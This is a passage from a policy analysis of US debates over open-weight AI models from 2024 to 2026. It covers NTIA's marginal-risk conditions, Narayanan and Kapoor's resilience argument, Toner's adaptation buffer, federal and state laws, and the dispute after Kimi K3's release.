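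In footnote 30, the agency supports its statement that commenters "generally agreed" on this approach by quoting 17 comments and citing Kapoor and colleagues' paper. Meta asked for a comparison with both closed models and older technology. Microsoft, which had backed licences for large models in 2023, recommended assessing marginal risk, as did Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing epidemics, credited Kapoor and colleagues by name for the advice to consider what open models add to existing technologies.

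A few commenters moved directly from the method to the policy they wanted. GitHub, a code-hosting company, wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted developers to be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". The health security centre's use of the same idea is more telling because a group concerned with pandemics has less commercial interest in open models.

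### Three conditions and six steps

NTIA set three conditions that a risk or benefit had to meet before it counted as marginal:

1. It is greater for a dual-use foundation model with open weights than for one with closed weights.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including web search and smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another name for weights).
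3. It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already widely available.

The first two conditions resemble the comparisons in Kapoor and colleagues' six-step test. But the three conditions determine only what to compare a model with, while the six steps also require the analyst to describe the attacker, examine society's defences and state the assumptions. An analysis could therefore satisfy NTIA's definition without explaining how an attack would work or who might stop it. NTIA addressed some of these gaps later, in its recommendations.

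The second condition, read literally, would exclude much of the harm for which the 2024 paper found the clearest added risk. Many image models need no more than 10 billion parameters, as NTIA noted, so models outside its definition can already make fake intimate images. The agency still listed content moderation and support for victims among the measures government might consider.

The third condition departs further from the paper, whose baseline excludes open models. NTIA counted only what a future model would add to the open models already available. This suits a decision about restricting the next release, but it lets the baseline rise with each release.

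NTIA anticipated part of this problem, warning that its method did not imply that releasing an unsafe open model is wise "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". It added that government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. NTIA did not explain how an official should apply this warning alongside the third condition, under which a model no more dangerous than its predecessors adds no marginal risk.

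### Monitoring first, with restriction as an option

NTIA (2024) announced the report on 30 July 2024 as support for making powerful models widely available, but the report itself is more guarded. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

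The possible actions NTIA left open included keeping weights private and requiring "pre-release model licensing" for some classes of model. Narayanan and Kapoor had opposed licensing since 2023. NTIA said that such burdensome measures should require significant evidence of risk, and it shared their concern about enforcement, since restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. It thought that in many cases other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters for fraudulent email, would be most effective.

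NTIA's main difficulty was timing. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". If the dangerous model is open, the evidence comes too late. NTIA's solution was to test the best closed models as a preview of what open models would soon be able to do. It called the time open models would take to catch up the "policymaking runway".

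The plan can work only if open models lag closed ones by long enough for the government to respond. By July 2026 that lag was down to about four to seven months in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, whereas NTIA's study took nine months from Biden's order to publication. If the government began a similar consultation after seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model, an open model could catch up before the consultation ended. At this pace, monitoring can work only if officials decide in advance how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. NTIA did recommend pairing each threshold with possible responses, but it also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond effectively to them.

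### How much influence this shows

NTIA cited Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, quoted a comment from their co-author Bommasani, and adopted a definition nearly identical to theirs. This suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor helped shape how the agency framed the question.

It is much harder to tell whether Kapoor and colleagues changed NTIA's answer. Biden had left licences out of the order before the paper existed. Many of the commenters sell open models or build on them, and would have opposed restrictions under any method. Some commenters also had ties to the paper, since Meta, GitHub and Mozilla employed some of its authors. The footnote quotes about one comment in twenty, all in support of its point, so it does not show how many people disagreed. NTIA also went against the authors' position by keeping licences as an option. The best-supported view is that Kapoor and colleagues gave officials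 and lobbyists a common vocabulary and made it easier to defend a decision that already had considerable support.

### Federal policy since January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). That order had commissioned NTIA's advice, which was never binding.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), lists faster innovation and more AI infrastructure among the plan's main aims. The administration encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release weights to developers. It justified this support on the grounds of innovation and American influence abroad, so its position resembled Narayanan and Kapoor's but did not depend on a finding of low marginal risk.

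Trump rejected licences more directly on 2 June 2026. His *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

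Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the final text forbids that approach. But the wording only prevents officials from using that section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, and doesn't stop Congress from creating one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also noted that a mandatory scheme would need a government test for dangerous models. Classified tests might begin to provide the accepted measures of risk that Carpenter and Ezell found lacking, at least for hacking, though outside researchers could not check the tests.

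Other parts of the order fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for protecting the targets of attacks. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. The order also selects models by measured ability, which avoids their complaint about compute thresholds. But it does not mention their work or marginal risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the administration reportedly edited the order to meet industry concerns, so pressure from companies is better documented as an influence than Narayanan and Kapoor's work.

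### State laws and the return of proposals to block models

States have passed stricter laws than the federal government, but they have not required licences either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

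Open developers can meet these duties as easily as closed ones, because the duties don't require developers to control what users do later. They also partly address what Narayanan and colleagues had called a "glaring absence" of transparency requirements in Biden's order. The three had wanted more disclosure, including information about training data, the workers who label it and how people use the finished model.

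In September 2026 senators from both parties were drafting a federal bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. They had published no text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. The draft would also override state AI laws and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If courts held that a developer had failed in that duty when somebody else removed an open model's safeguards, the duty could discourage open release in the way Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about in 2023.

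In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of progress. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each frontier model. The government could then block the model's release, its use inside the company or even its training if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

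Amodei would license the testers and does not call his scheme a licence for developers. In practice it could be hard to distinguish from one, because a company would have to submit to tests and the results could stop it from going ahead. The scheme is close to what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, and it resembles the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023.

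Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about capture apply here, since Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply. But the plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would place little burden on small developers unless they wanted to build on a model that the government had kept from open release. Amodei also argued that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger the public. The same reasoning is a problem for a domestic law, which cannot block a release by a foreign developer. Amodei would deal with China separately, through controls on chips and data centres and better protection of American model weights.

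One proposed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because people could continue the research with older models.

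Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The Senate draft would instead replace state rules. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. However, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

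## The dispute over nonproliferation and resilience, 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put less effort into keeping capable models away from people who might misuse them, and more into protecting the targets those people would attack. They call this goal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Others in AI policy doubt that society can build these defences before dangerous AI capabilities spread.

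### Looking for safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that whether a model's answer does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. They had already made this point about scam emails and now extended it to biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

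They therefore wanted the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be placed where attackers use a model's output. They also recommended measuring marginal risk. They thought red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is "always yes". They wanted outsiders to lead this work because a developer that built the strongest possible attack with its own model would have to admit that it was releasing something it couldn't make safe.

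Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions, such as computer-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed fake intimate images as well, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nudes, because that inconveniences users much less than refusing all emails. The same reasoning could justify refusing a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses, even if some of the people asking are honest. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor's correction about intimate images is close to this view.

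Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the developer of a closed model can review a customer's past requests, which they considered far easier than building safety into the model. They proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

### Resilience in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the alternative most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which had large effects but which people adopted over decades and kept under control. They repeated their 2023 arguments about enforcement and concentration, and added that nonproliferation is brittle. If society's main protection is that attackers can't get a capable model, one theft of weights or one cheaper training method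 removes it. They also argued that restricting models to a few companies would give only those companies' researchers the deep access that safety research needs.

Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should be useful no matter what AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, and setting up early warning systems. But they concede that promoting open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting such models "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

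Their support for open release therefore depends partly on a forecast, and Narayanan seems to have become more guarded about that forecast. In 2025, according to O'Reilly, he did not expect even recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to break the usual pattern of slow adoption. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

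In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from political legitimacy. They write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as guesses. This is a strong objection to rules that assume superintelligence is coming, but a weaker one to rules aimed at hacking ability, which government institutes in Britain and the United States now measure.

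### The terrorist case and Toner's answer

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation as a defence against terrorists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes the three parts of their plan: tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft, and building safeguards into models. She explains that such plans rest on the reasoning that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, that current defences can't reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions.

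Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks all of this is basically right but rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. A fixed capability is harder to control because, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2023, it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

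Unlike many supporters of open models, Toner thinks this argument is incomplete, because the attacks would still be possible. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare. For example, infrastructure operators could rework their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that can be produced quickly. Toner supports modest delays to open release to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting so that preparation can start sooner.

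A delay and the work done during it depend on each other. Suppose that 1,000 water utilities run software that a new closed model can break into, and that an equally capable open model will follow in six months. A government could delay the open model by another three months.

| Utilities repaired each month | Still exposed after 6 months | Still exposed after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
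| 50 | 700 | 550 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 |

If nobody repairs anything, the extra three months only postpone the attacks, which has some value but leaves every utility exposed. At 100 repairs a month, the same delay protects 300 more utilities. Raising the pace from 50 to 100 repairs a month also protects 300 more within the original six months.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to human misuse and says she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

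### The reply to Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the wisest things he had read about AI, and asked what would follow if it were wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2028. He also suggested that if AI were an "abnormal" technology, the government might have to stop companies from selling products that were too dangerous.

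Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They began by separating their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but attackers don't have to wait for organisations to do so, and slow adoption therefore offers no protection against misuse. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

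They then gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. An executive order banning open models would have all three, while a licensing law passed by Congress would have only the first two. But a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA would have the same two marks, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour better screening. The difference is that screening inconveniences a small number of buyers and works against attackers who don't use AI, whereas withholding a model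 takes it away from everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that an intervention is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists, and this point supports their argument better than the three marks do.

Thompson had not said which restrictions he wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that they inferred what his view would require, so they may be arguing against a stricter policy than he would defend.

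### Uranium, chips and the slide towards licences

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck for AI. They wrote that a rival, especially a state, can match the best models within months.

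Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own chip production is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a "modest" intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but think they are far less effective at keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. Under Toner's distinction, both views can be right, because chip controls can limit who trains the largest models but can't stop someone from running a model with last year's capabilities on a few chips.

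Narayanan and Kapoor expect a government that insists on containment to keep asking for more power. Chip controls would leave open models available, so the government would restrict those. Attackers could still pay to use closed models, so it would restrict access to those too, and it would then need a licensing system with continuing authority over releases. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of intervention to say where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries.

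Events since May give this warning some support. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, refer to a US action in June that prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. But President Trump's executive order that month disclaimed mandatory licensing, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and "declined it". (Mozilla campaigns for open source software, and Kapoor is a senior fellow there.) Governments can evidently restrict access to some models without going on to require licenses or ban open models. Toner's position also answers the challenge, since she would accept a delay but not permanent containment.

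### The encryption precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor cite US encryption policy in the 1990s as an example of failed restriction. The government limited exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. As a contrasting case, they mention that Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

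The encryption case shows that officials can overestimate a technology's danger and underestimate its benefits. It is a less reliable guide to whether AI's benefits will outweigh its risks, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can be used to attack other people. The legal precedent may not apply to model weights either. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but he wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

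### Defences against hacking and biological attack

Computer security is a closer comparison. When self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, released patches faster, and paid outsiders to report flaws, but nobody responded by restricting access to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fuzzers and similar tools have been free to download for years and have come to be used mainly for defense.

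The authors acknowledge that attackers had a large advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. They think government action might have reduced the damage, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk this time. They want AI-assisted security testing for such organisations, and rewards for people who find flaws in products not made by technology companies.

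The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute that shows where this plan is vulnerable. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, called that overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work at once, but most of the organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about do not.

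On biology, the authors stress that an attacker needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments could screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt an attack with AI's help to find gaps in defences.

Amodei doubts that defence can keep up with biological attacks. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus using "widely available materials". Developing and distributing a defence, he argues, takes years even in the best case, as with the American programme for Covid vaccines. If he is right about the materials, screening and tracking would miss much of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address this kind of attack, and that is the most serious gap in their case for resilience.

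Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another weakness, which is that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They write that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known" for competence at these. Restricting a few companies is easier, because the president can sometimes do it alone. They answer that the country will need better government for every later technology too. Better government is a reasonable long-term aim, but it doesn't help a hospital this year. A fair comparison would therefore weigh the resilience a government is likely to achieve, which may be patchy, against nonproliferation that leaks in practice.

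### How far open models trail closed ones

The May essay puts the gap between the best models and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months". Most measured gaps are close to this, though some are longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to a closed model from the previous December. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

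These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured gap of four months would actually be nearly eight. It also warned that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

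Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, brought the question to a much wider public. Moonshot described it as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, considered it roughly level with the best public models of early 2026 for coding and estimated the lag at about four to six months, according to Dellinger's *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (2026).

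Most people can't run such a model on their own computers, even when its weights are open. The chips needed to run the full version of K3 cost several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already selling access to K3 when its weights came out on 27 July. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024 to make hosts monitor for misuse. For models of this size, that monitoring could cover many users, though not a government or criminal group that can pay for its own chips.

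The gap could also widen. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, and he expects limits on chips and distillation to slow Chinese developers. Ball doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks such controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of strong open models also depends on a few mostly Chinese companies continuing to give them away, and Ball was surprised that China's government still allowed this. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the gap is now months rather than years, but they go too far in calling the spread of each capability inevitable.

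### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. There was some basis for this caution, as AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

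Parts of this episode are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's views. Anthropic acted without a licensing law, and it used the model to strengthen defences. They called Glasswing important but insufficient, and accepted that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". They had also said that voluntary testing before release could give defenders an advantage by allowing them time to prepare.

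Glasswing was meant to increase resilience, but it worked by limiting who could get a capable model, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by nonproliferation. They wrote in their 2025 essay that such measures, with limited exceptions, reduce resilience. Glasswing also depended on closed weights, because publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Their 2024 judgment that open models added little hacking risk assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Glasswing was an attempt to make that assumption true, which required restricting access to the model.

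The episode therefore supports Toner's position more clearly than Narayanan and Kapoor's. If open models lag by four to seven months, an equally capable one would appear between August and November 2026, though a jump this large may take longer to match. Organisations outside the programme had until then to prepare without the model, and they include most of the hospitals and small agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most at risk.

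### The quarrel of July 2026

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. Ball called open development a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but said he might accept open weights at K3's level of "marginal risk". Kapoor and colleagues had helped to popularise that term. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, warned that greater scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

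On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Nvidia has a clear interest in open models because it sells the chips needed to run them. Newcomer reported that more than 200 startups and investors also wrote to the administration to oppose a ban on Chinese models, because they feared having to pay far more for closed ones.

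Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He also feared that China's government could train a model in secret, which a ban on open weights wouldn't affect either. He proposed limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

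He disagreed with the letter. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle both questions before release. Kapoor and colleagues had also asked for evidence in 2024, but they would not have delayed the release of every capable model until that evidence was available.

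Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of opposing everything that makes open models good. Amodei's statement leaves room for that suspicion, because it doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails a compulsory test. The developer of a closed model could add safeguards and try again, but this is harder for the developer of an open model because users can remove the safeguards. For the most dangerous capabilities, a compulsory test could therefore amount to a ban on open release. In November Amodei did propose letting the government block models that failed.

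Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important writing up to August 2026 includes no essay on the dispute, but the enforcement problem they raised in 2023 applies to Amodei's tests. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.
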